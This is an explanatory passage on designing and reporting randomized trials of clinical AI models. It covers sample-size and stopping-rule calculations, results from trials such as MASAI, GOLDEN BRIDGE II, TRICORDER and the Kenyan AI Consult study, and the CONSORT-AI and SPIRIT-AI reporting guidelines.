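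A trial shows non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin. Suppose 4 percent of women in the control arm are recalled. With 220,000 women in each arm and no allowance for clustering, the 95 percent interval extends about 1.2 per 1,000 on either side of the estimate. If the AI arm had 0.5 extra recalls per 1,000, the interval would run from −0.7 to 1.7 and the AI would pass. With one extra recall per 1,000, the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.2 and the AI would fail, although the estimate is well below the margin.

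Careless trial conduct makes non-inferiority easier to show. If readers in the AI arm ignore the AI, the two arms will produce similar results and the AI will appear no worse than standard care. Researchers should therefore also analyse the cases in which readers used the AI as the protocol required.

An average result can hide harm to one group of patients. EDITH will report results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. But as in studies of accuracy, a trial would have to be ten times as large to give equally reliable results for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients. Testing many groups also produces false findings. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Researchers usually name a few groups in advance and treat other differences as leads for further study. If the model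 shows signs of harming a group, a hospital may sensibly choose not to use it for that group before the evidence is conclusive.

### Safety monitoring and stopping rules

Someone must be able to stop a trial early if patients in one arm are doing clearly worse. In drug trials, this is the job of an independent committee that sees the results by arm while the researchers do not. Trials of models can use the same kind of committee.

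Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments were equally good. Researchers who check four times during a trial, and stop whenever the p-value is below 0.05, have about a 13 percent chance of declaring a false difference. Researchers therefore require stronger evidence at early checks. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol of a trial of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, planned one check after half the patients and required a p-value of 0.005 to declare a benefit then, compared with 0.05 at the end.

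Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. A trial of hospital and home care for sick infants planned three checks for benefit, with significance thresholds of 0.00005, 0.0039 and 0.0184. Its committee also reviewed safety every three months and could recommend stopping if deaths differed at the ordinary 0.05 level (*Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign*). This asymmetry suits trials of clinical models because stopping early for benefit leaves hospitals with an uncertain estimate of the effect, while continuing despite harm leads to more deaths.

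A trial of a model also needs technical stopping rules. The alert might stop working at one hospital after a software change, or start firing for every patient. A daily count of alerts at each site would reveal both faults long before any difference in deaths appeared. The committee should decide in advance who may switch the model off at night and whether the trial can resume with a repaired version.

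### Sample size for a sepsis-alert trial

Consider an invented trial of a sepsis alert among patients whose risk score crosses the threshold. In the control arm 15 percent of them die, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 13 percent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of patients per arm:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

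Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 percent significance, which limits the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. The value of z₂ is 0.842 for 80 percent power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The result is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.02²

n = 7.85 × 0.2406 / 0.0004 ≈ 4,720

If patients are randomized individually, the trial needs about 4,720 per arm to detect a fall of two percentage points. This number depends most on the size of the effect, and detecting a fall of one point would take about 19,500 patients per arm.

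If they randomize hospitals, they need more patients, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. With m patients per hospital, the researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 200 patients per hospital and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. Each arm then needs about 14,100 patients, or 71 hospitals.

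The assumed ICC is realistic but slightly optimistic. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues calculated the ICC for deaths among patients in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units from 2020 to 2023, and found values from 0.008 to 0.022 depending on the group of patients. At 0.022, each arm would need 127 hospitals. Enrolling more patients at each hospital reduces the number of hospitals needed, but only to a limit. With an ICC of 0.01, each arm still needs 52 hospitals if each enrolls 1,000 patients, and at least 47 however many each enrolls.

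With these numbers, contamination would have to reduce the measured effect of the alert by about 42 percent before a trial that randomized patients needed as many people as one that randomized hospitals. A smaller trial that randomizes patients, with some contamination, may therefore be the better way to find out whether an alert works at all, although it will understate the benefit.

The choice of patients matters even more. If the researchers counted deaths among everyone on the ward, and only 5 percent of those patients had a chance of benefiting, the two-point fall would shrink to a tenth of a point. With a ward death rate of 3 percent, the trial would need about 450,000 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering.

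The cluster trial could enrol its patients quickly. A hospital with 25 eligible patients a week would reach 200 in eight weeks, so most of the time would go into persuading 142 hospitals to take part and connecting the model to their records. Publicly funded UK trials cost £2,987 per participant, and at that rate about 28,200 patients would cost £84 million. The researchers could greatly reduce that cost by using records the hospitals already keep to count deaths.

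## What randomized trials of clinical models have found

Most published randomized trials of clinical models report a benefit, but few measured deaths, strokes or other patient outcomes. The newest broad review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), covers 54 trials from 17 countries, with 17 of the trials in the United States and eight in China. Forty trials (74 percent) favoured the model on their main outcome, nine found no clear difference, four had mixed results and one favoured the control group.

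Seventeen trials tested models that recognize patterns in images or signals, such as polyps on a colonoscopy video. Fifteen tested models that predict risk or advise clinicians, and their results varied most. The other 22 tested chatbots and apps that adapt to the user, for example to help people manage a chronic disease, and had the most consistently positive results. The review leaves out studies done purely in radiology settings, and an earlier review by Han and colleagues found 86 trials up to 2023, so it is not a full count of trials.

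The figure of 74 percent probably makes the models look better than they are. Ceccarelli and colleagues classified results as positive or neutral based partly on how each trial's own authors interpreted them. Twelve trials compared the model with a waiting list or no intervention, and a chatbot that does better than a waiting list may still be no better than a leaflet. Ceccarelli and colleagues also counted diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, so a "clinical" benefit may mean only that doctors found more lesions.

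In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of 31 trials on heart disease and stroke, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) separated these outcomes more carefully. Twenty-two trials (71 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, but only three used what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint (death, a new vascular event such as a stroke, or return of the disease), and all three found a benefit. All six trials that measured how long a procedure or examination took found that AI saved time. The reviewers rated only seven of the 31 trials at low risk of bias, mainly because staff and patients usually knew who was using the AI.

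Of the 31 trials in the table by Ong and colleagues, 13 (42 percent) took place at a single site. The share was 59 percent in an older review of 39 trials by Lam and colleagues, which *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarizes. In the table by Ong and colleagues, 10 of the 13 single-site trials were positive, compared with 12 of the 18 at several sites. Single-site trials might be expected to give more favorable results because enthusiasts often run them, but with so few trials, this difference could easily be chance.

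### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard care, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI arm, the program Transpara sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, with suspicious areas marked on the image. Early analyses found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers detected by 29 percent without increasing false positives, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

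The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screens. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm over two years. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20 percent, and AI-supported screening met it because the upper limit of the interval was below 1.20.

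The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the other, a difference that could well be due to chance. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this small, according to the sample-size formula for two proportions.

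Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI arm and 262 in the control arm, a difference of 76, but the AI arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the two groups started with about the same number of cancers, most of the extra 76 would not have been noticed within two years without the AI. Some would have appeared later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the women had surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need, a harm known as overdiagnosis.

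The reported rise in sensitivity, from 74 to 81 percent, does not show whether the extra cancers found with AI would have stayed harmless. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the cancers found in the following two years (interval cancers). Finding more harmless cancers would therefore raise sensitivity too. If the AI arm had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control arm, its sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78 percent. The next screening rounds will be more informative. Radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women at those rounds if the AI only found cancers earlier, but not if the extra cancers would have stayed harmless. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for studies of those rounds.

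The results come from one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI product, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. For a service like Sweden's, the trial gives good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers, but it gives no evidence that fewer women will die of breast cancer.

### Electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan

Researchers at two Taiwanese hospitals tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients, under the care of 39 doctors, to two groups. For one group, the doctors received the model's report and a warning if the patient was at high risk. The other group received standard care. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Topol reviewed 88 published randomized trials of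 medical AI and found none before this one with death as the main outcome.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent in the control group, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The true benefit could therefore range from less than one to 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

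The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, as expected if the alerts were responsible. The hazard ratio in this group was 0.69, and patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Among the high-risk patients, 0.2 percent of those with alerts died of heart disease, compared with 2.4 percent of those without. This secondary result is too good to take at face value, because few treatments reduce deaths by more than 90 percent. The confidence interval runs from a 44 to a 99 percent reduction, so the number of such deaths must have been small.

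The researchers say they cannot yet fully explain how the alerts saved lives, and a warning that a patient may die does not tell the doctor what is wrong. The mechanism was more obvious in another Taiwanese trial in the review by Ong and colleagues. In that trial of 43,234 patients, AI reading of ECGs for a type of heart attack shortened the time from arrival to the opening of the blocked artery by 14 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also reports that ECG models have worked in different ways in different settings. A hospital with few intensive care beds might therefore benefit much less from the mortality alert than the Taiwanese hospitals did.

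### Stroke care in China

The GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial randomized 77 Chinese hospitals and enrolled 21,603 patients with acute ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026, *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*). Doctors at 38 of the hospitals had a system that analysed brain images, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment (AuntMinnie, *CDSS improves outcomes among stroke patients*). The other 39 hospitals gave usual care.

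The main outcome was a new stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease within three months. Its rate was about a quarter lower in the hospitals with the system (hazard ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). This is some of the strongest evidence that a clinical model can improve a patient outcome, because the trial was large, covered many hospitals and measured events that matter to patients.

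It is less clear how much of the benefit came from machine learning. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II Data Summary from ISC24* describes the trial as open-label, meaning that staff knew which arm they were in, and the intervention as multifaceted. Much of the benefit might have come from reminders to prescribe standard drugs after a stroke, which a hospital can send using simple rules. A third arm with the reminders but not the image analysis would have separated their effects. This uncertainty matters less to a hospital deciding whether to buy the whole package than to someone who wants to know whether the model works.

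The review by Ong and colleagues pooled GOLDEN BRIDGE II with two smaller trials of image-based decision support and found a similar reduction in major cardiovascular events, from 4.3 to 3.2 percent. This adds little independent confirmation, because GOLDEN BRIDGE II supplied more than 90 percent of the patients and the pooled result lost statistical significance when the reviewers left out any one trial.

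### Two heart tools that did not show a benefit

PROTEUS tested AI analysis of stress echocardiograms, ultrasound scans that show how the heart responds to exertion. Doctors use these scans to decide which patients need coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The trial enrolled 2,213 patients at several UK hospitals and compared decisions made with and without the AI. It was designed only to show that decisions made with the AI were no worse, and it did not show this.

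That result leaves it largely unclear whether the AI made decisions better or worse. Ong and colleagues give the difference in AUC for appropriate referral as 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.39. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so the interval includes both a very large improvement and a very large deterioration. Chen and Oberst list PROTEUS as a "failed" trial and contrast it with the more positive INSPIRE trials, in which doctors received antibiotic recommendations that used a model's estimate of whether the infection would resist treatment.

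The TRICORDER trial, which had a clearer result, tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and an ECG for 15 seconds, then uses three algorithms to check for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. Regulators had authorized all three algorithms. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues randomly assigned 205 UK general practices, with more than 1.5 million registered patients, to receive the stethoscopes and training or to continue routine care (*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, 2026).

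After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than practices without it. The ratio of diagnosis rates was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02, so an increase of more than about 2 percent is unlikely. Doctors had used the device for only 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, or about 18 per 1,000 patients. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use fell over time in some practices because the stethoscope added steps to each appointment and worked poorly with the records system.

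The researchers also found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure among patients examined with the stethoscope as among those who were not. Medcalf presents this as a sign that the device works when doctors use it, but patients were not randomly assigned to be examined with it. Doctors are more likely to listen to the heart of a breathless patient with swollen ankles, and such patients would have more heart failure even if the stethoscope contained no AI. The only randomized comparison was between practices, and it showed no gain.

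### Language models for clinicians and patients

Trials of generative AI are numerous but small. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* covers 73 trials with a total of 24,150 participants. The median trial had 100 participants and the largest had 2,671. Half of the reports came from Asia.

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult was much larger, with 9,691 patients. It took place in 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the electronic record with or without AI Consult. The tool sent what an officer had typed, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and automatically returned advice on diagnosis and treatment.

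The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports failures in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the control arm. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

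The raw results slightly favour the control arm, but the adjusted result favours the AI, probably because the split of patients between the two arms differed across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw comparison is misleading and the adjustment is right. Still, the evidence of benefit is weak because the direction of the estimate depends on the adjustment.

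The trial was also too small to detect the effect it estimated, about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, a trial would need about 10,800 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering by officer. This trial analysed fewer than half that number. Simulations suggested that a trial of deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend theirs.

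Results for the officers' work were better. In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. An earlier quality-improvement study of an almost identical tool, covering about 40,000 visits to the same network, also found fewer errors. These judgments rely on written notes, however, and a tool that comments on the notes may improve the writing more than the care. In the trial, AI Consult did not significantly improve antibiotic use, reduce wrong prescriptions for malaria drugs or increase treatment of high blood pressure. It saved a little money, since antibiotics cost 15 US cents less per patient and the language model cost 4 cents.

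Red alerts appeared when the model flagged something in an officer's notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. The panel rated 72 percent of their decisions about whether to follow it as unjustified.

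The researchers note that Penda already audits its officers' work, so the tool had less room to improve care than it might have in a poorly run clinic. They judged none of the 33 serious adverse events to be related to the tool, but they acknowledge that a trial with six deaths in total provides very little evidence about rare harms.

Many other trials of language models measure people's opinions rather than patients' health. In a 2026 trial of 107 patients with a suspected inherited disease of the heart muscle, specialists compared assessments that cardiologists had written with and without help from the language model AMIE. They preferred the AI-assisted version in 47 percent of cases and the unassisted one in 33 percent. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested language models that help patients prepare for a doctor's appointment.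 Its main outcome was participants' rating of the experience right after the conversation. Three independent doctors also rated samples of the conversations for medical safety and quality, a useful check because patients can be pleased with bad advice. Neither outcome can show whether the appointment led to better treatment.

### Finding more polyps in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy shows how far a surrogate endpoint can be from patient benefit. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer over many years. AI systems mark possible polyps on the live video. Ceccarelli and colleagues found six randomized trials of such systems, all of which measured how often doctors detected adenomas. Image-recognition models as a group, including these systems, consistently improved diagnostic accuracy.

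There is a good argument for using adenoma detection as a surrogate. Patients of doctors who find many adenomas tend to develop fewer bowel cancers later, and a removed adenoma cannot become cancer. But doctors with high detection rates may also remove polyps more completely, or take more care in other ways that AI does not change. The extra adenomas AI finds are also likely to be mostly small, because doctors rarely miss large ones, and few small adenomas ever become cancer.

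Suppose that AI raises the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40 to 45 percent. Among 10,000 patients, doctors would find adenomas in 500 more. If one in 50 of those 500 would otherwise have developed cancer, AI would prevent ten cancers. If the figure were one in 1,000, it would prevent half a cancer on average. In both cases, the trial would show the same gain in detection, and all 500 patients would have a growth removed, with a small risk of bleeding. Many would also have to return earlier for another colonoscopy.

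A trial that measured cancers directly would have to be enormous. If 0.5 percent of patients develop bowel cancer within ten years and AI prevents a tenth of those cases, the trial would need about 297,000 patients in each arm and a decade of follow-up. Researchers therefore measure adenoma detection instead, but this practical reason does not make it a more reliable surrogate. A practical compromise would be to report large and small adenomas separately, then use cancer registries to follow patients from several trials together.

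### Loss of clinicians' own skill

Doctors who rely on a model may become worse at working without it. The main clinical evidence for this also comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at several centres before and after doctors began using it regularly, and found that doctors detected adenomas less often afterwards. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* cites the study as a warning.

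The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. The patients may have changed, or doctors may have used AI for certain cases, leaving a different mix for the colonoscopies without it. A randomized trial could test AI's effect on doctors' unaided performance by assigning some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then comparing how both groups perform unaided.

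Loss of skill matters when the software fails, when a doctor moves to a hospital without it, and above all when the model is wrong and the doctor has to notice. It could also distort trials in which the same doctors treat both groups. If regular use of AI made them worse at unaided work, the control patients would receive worse care than before the trial, and the AI would appear more helpful than it is. A tool that explains its corrections may have the opposite effect, by teaching clinicians something. The Kenyan researchers call for studies of which designs encourage critical thinking and which encourage staff to rely on the software instead.

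### How well accuracy predicts benefit

Publication bias makes the overall success rate look better than it is, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Suppose that every positive trial was published but only half of the others were. The 14 trials without a positive result in the review by Ceccarelli and colleagues would then represent 28, and the true success rate would be 40 out of 68, or 59 percent instead of 74. Nobody knows how large the bias is, and Ong and colleagues had too few trials of each outcome to test for it. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who counted trials of AI-enabled devices, want the FDA to require manufacturers of Class II and III devices to register a prospective trial before clearance, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026). Registration would at least make it possible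 to count the trials that never report a result.

The large trials are less exposed to this problem because a study of 205 general practices is hard to hide. Their results are more mixed than the reviews' averages. The ECG alert and the Chinese stroke system improved patient outcomes. MASAI showed that AI could save work without a large rise in missed cancers. The stethoscope did not increase diagnoses, and AI Consult did not clearly reduce treatment failure, although both had done well in tests of accuracy or advice.

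The trials seem to have succeeded or failed depending on whether staff acted on the output. In MASAI, the AI's output determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so staff could not ignore it. The Chinese researchers built their stroke system into every participating hospital's information system, according to BMJ Group, whereas British doctors had to use a separate stethoscope during a short appointment. Five or six trials in different diseases cannot prove this explanation, and the stroke system differed from the stethoscope in many other ways. But the explanation is consistent with what researchers saw in general practices and in Kenya, where they measured use directly.

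A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help patients. Accuracy is more useful for choosing which models to test in a trial, because an inaccurate model can help only by luck. The link between accuracy and benefit is strongest when the output automatically triggers an effective action, and weakest when a busy person has to read the output, believe it and change a plan.

Most of these results also concern models that their makers have since replaced or soon will. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara on women screened in 2021 and 2022. AI Consult ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and the Kenyan researchers describe their result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A newer model might well give better advice, but reviewers already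 approved of 92 percent of the advice in the Kenyan clinics' red alerts, so most of the room for improvement was in what the officers did with it.

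## Reporting standards for trial protocols and results

Hospitals and doctors usually learn about a trial from the researchers' published article, which may leave out the model's version, its alert threshold or what happened when data were missing. A reporting guideline is a checklist of the facts researchers should include so that others can judge the study.

An entry in the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials protocols* warns that a poorly designed trial can satisfy every item in a guideline by fully describing its faults. For example, if the reviewers who decide which patients had sepsis know which patients were in the alert arm, the researchers can satisfy the guideline's item on blinding by saying so, but their result will still be biased. The disclosure lets readers see the problem and trust the result less.

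### Which guideline applies when

| Study | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Building or validating a prediction model on stored data | TRIPOD+AI |
| Measuring the accuracy of a diagnostic model | STARD-AI |
| Early live use by a few clinicians | DECIDE-AI |
| Protocol of a randomized trial | SPIRIT 2025 with SPIRIT-AI |
| Results of a randomized trial | CONSORT 2025 with CONSORT-AI |

TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI cover the stages before a model affects anyone's care. DECIDE-AI applies to small supervised pilots, during which developers still adjust the model. Fosset and colleagues note that the guideline explains how to document those updates. The guideline also covers how easily clinicians could use the model and how often they agreed with it.

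SPIRIT and CONSORT are guidelines for randomized trials of any treatment, and SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI add items to them for trials involving AI. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, and the same working group published CONSORT-AI at the same time. The group had announced the project in a 2019 article, which Chen, Pierson and colleagues cited when they suggested borrowing from the rules for drugs.

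Researchers write the protocol before the trial and the report after it, so a reader with both can see what changed. If the protocol named deaths as the main outcome but the report leads with time to antibiotics, the researchers may have picked the result that looked better.

The working group began with 29 candidate items. It put them to 103 experts in an online survey, then to 31 people at a two-day meeting in Birmingham in January 2020, where an item needed 80 percent of the votes to pass. Fourteen items passed for CONSORT-AI. The group had few trials to learn from, since its 2019 search of the US trial registry found only seven completed AI trials with published results.

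### What the AI items cover

The two AI guidelines cover largely the same ground. The protocol states what researchers plan to do, and the report states what they did.

Researchers must name the version of the model, say whether earlier studies used the same one, and describe any change during the trial. Without this information, a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested. Reviewers who combine several trials of one brand may be averaging the results of different models.

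*Input data.* Researchers must describe how they obtained, selected and prepared the model's input data, and which data were good enough to use. This quality requirement is separate from the rules on which patients could enrol, because an eligible patient may move during a scan and make the image unusable. If the report leaves out such exclusions, readers cannot judge how the model would perform on all of a hospital's patients. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of tumours on usable scans, but 8 percent of scans are unusable. If tumours are equally common on both kinds of scan, a hospital that relied on the model alone would detect only about 83 percent of them.

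Some sepsis models give no score when a blood test is missing, while others fill in a typical value, which can make a very sick patient look healthy. A reader who doesn't know which method the researchers used cannot judge whether the model is safe on wards that do fewer tests. At the Birmingham meeting, the reporting item on poor or missing inputs first got 77 percent of the votes, too few to pass, and was accepted only after the group reworded it.

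A trial report should list the hardware and software needed to install the model at each site and any local adjustments. If researchers retrained the model at each hospital, another hospital cannot expect the same result unless it knows how to repeat the retraining.

Researchers must state what the model produced, such as a probability or an alarm, and how staff used it in decisions, including the threshold for acting and any difference between what staff were meant to do and what they did. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a trial failed because the model was bad or because staff ignored a good one. The trials of the stethoscope and of AI Consult were informative largely because the researchers measured how clinicians used the tools.

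In some systems a person chooses the input, for instance by marking the part of a tissue slide for the model to analyse. The trial report should state who did this, what training they had and what skills they needed to interpret the output. Without these details, a clinic cannot judge whether its own staff would get similar results, and readers cannot tell whether a mistake came from the user or the model.

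*Analysis of errors.* Researchers should describe the model's errors and how they found them. A doctor cannot tell from average accuracy whether the model fails at random or mostly in, say, patients with kidney disease. Researchers who did no such analysis can satisfy the item by explaining why not.

The trial report must state whether others can obtain the model or its code, and on what terms. A maker can comply by stating that neither is available. If the report omits this information, other researchers don't know whether they could check the result on their own patients.

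### A sepsis alert described badly and well

Both of the following descriptions are invented. The first leaves out nearly everything a reader needs:

> An AI system in the electronic health record monitored patients in the intervention group for sepsis. It alerted clinicians to high-risk patients, whom they treated according to their clinical judgment.

The second describes the same intervention adequately:

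> We tested version 3.1 of the model, the version used in our silent trial, and the maker did not change it during the study. Every 15 minutes, the model used age, vital signs and blood tests from the records system to estimate each adult inpatient's risk of developing sepsis within six hours. If the latest vital signs were more than eight hours old, which was the case for 4 percent of patient-hours, the screen showed "no score" and nurses continued their usual checks. If a lactate result was missing, the model used the other inputs. When the risk reached 10 percent, the ward nurse's phone showed the estimate and the measurements that had changed most. Nurses, who had taken a one-hour course, had to examine the patient within 30 minutes, and did so in time for 71 percent of alerts. They had to call a doctor if they suspected infection, and the doctor decided on treatment. Two doctors reviewed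 every case of sepsis that had no earlier alert, and their findings are in the results. The maker sells the model but does not release its code. Researchers may apply to test it on their own data.

A hospital that records vital signs only every 12 hours can see from the second version that it would have no score about a third of the time. If the trial found no benefit, readers would also know that nurses were late for 29 percent of alerts, which may be part of the reason. Researchers can keep the longer text out of the main article, since CONSORT allows details in an online supplement.

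### The 2025 revisions

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2010 version with a 30-item checklist. Several of the changes matter for clinical models.

The CONSORT 2010 checklist required researchers to report "all important harms", which left them to decide which harms were important. The 2025 checklist covers all harms and unintended events, and researchers must also explain how they defined and looked for them. An expanded checklist published with the *CONSORT 2025 statement* adds who assessed the harms and whether the assessors knew which arm a patient was in.

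The expanded checklist now requires researchers to describe both the planned intervention and how staff actually delivered it. If the comparison is usual care, they must also describe that care. In a sepsis trial, readers would then learn whether the control hospitals already had an older alert.

A new section on open science covers trial registration, conflicts of interest, and where readers can find the protocol, statistical analysis plan, de-identified patient data and analysis code. With the data and code, an outsider could check whether an adjustment changed the direction of a result, as it did in the Kenyan trial. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) describes similar changes to SPIRIT, which now has 34 items, including an open-science section and more on harms and on describing the intervention.

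Nobody appears to have updated the AI guidelines to match. Hopewell and colleagues plan to work with the leaders of CONSORT's extensions to align the extensions with the main guideline, and advise researchers to use the existing versions until then. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* includes projects registered in 2026 but no new version of CONSORT-AI, and the network's list for protocols has no new version of SPIRIT-AI.

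CONSORT-AI attaches its items to the numbering of the 2010 CONSORT checklist, which changed in 2025. Item 5 used to cover the intervention and now covers funding and conflicts of interest. Item 19 used to cover harms and now covers who could see the random allocation sequence. Researchers who use CONSORT-AI with the 2025 checklist have to match the items themselves.

### Trials of language models

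The larger gap concerns generative AI, which CONSORT-AI predates. According to *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (October 2026), no existing guideline specifically covers randomized trials of these systems. Checklists exist for other studies of language models, including TRIPOD-LLM and the *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026). Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) wrote *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* to help researchers choose among such checklists.

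A version name is not enough to identify what a trial of a language model tested. Several models with different abilities have been called GPT-4. The same model may also behave differently on a public website than when a researcher's own software connects to it directly, because the company can add hidden instructions and web search to the website. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, can change the reading level of the answers or block certain topics.

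Two trials that name the same model version could also have tested tools of quite different reliability if their settings differed. In one experiment that the review cites, researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times each at five levels of "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. At the lowest level, the leading diagnosis was always right when the model had the physical examination findings. At a temperature of 1.0, it was right 89 percent of the time, and the average number of different diagnoses across the repetitions rose from 4.5 to about 26.

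CONSORT-AI requires only the model's version, but researchers who want others to be able to repeat the trial should also report the dates of use, how they accessed the model, the system prompt, the settings and any documents the model could retrieve.

The items on input data also fit chatbots poorly. The working group had scans and laboratory results in mind, for which researchers can set a minimum quality in advance. A resolution limit can't catch a poor input such as a patient's message that "my chest feels funny." Researchers can still report which languages the tool accepted, whether users typed freely or filled in a form, and how the tool handled unclear messages. They can also state which private information users were told not to enter, and what happened when someone entered it.

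### What audits of published trials have found

The first large audit since CONSORT-AI's release came out in 2024 and covered 65 trials published up to September 2022. The median trial met 90 percent of the applicable items. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* also quotes this figure. Only ten of the trial reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI.

The 90 percent figure is limited evidence that trials reported their models well, because 37 of the 51 items came from the general CONSORT checklist. A report could leave out the five AI items that trials most often omitted (the model version, the criteria for input data, the handling of poor inputs, the error analysis and access to the model) and still meet 46 of 51 items, or 90 percent. Only 20 percent of trials gave the version as required, and 42 percent explained whether others could get the model or its code. Only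 31 percent said where to find the full protocol. Every trial stated what the model's output was and how it contributed to decisions.

*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* examined 19 trial reports and 21 protocols and found that both tended to lack information on input data, errors and access.

The newest audit, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 trial reports published up to April 2026. Nearly all the trials tested language models.

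| AI item | Reports that covered it fully |
|---|---|
| Output of the model | 95% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 51% |
| Access to the model or code | 42% |
| Analysis of errors | 36% |
| Human role in handling inputs, and expertise | 34% |
| Installation at the trial site | 28% |
| Model version | 23% |
| How researchers obtained and selected inputs | 12% |
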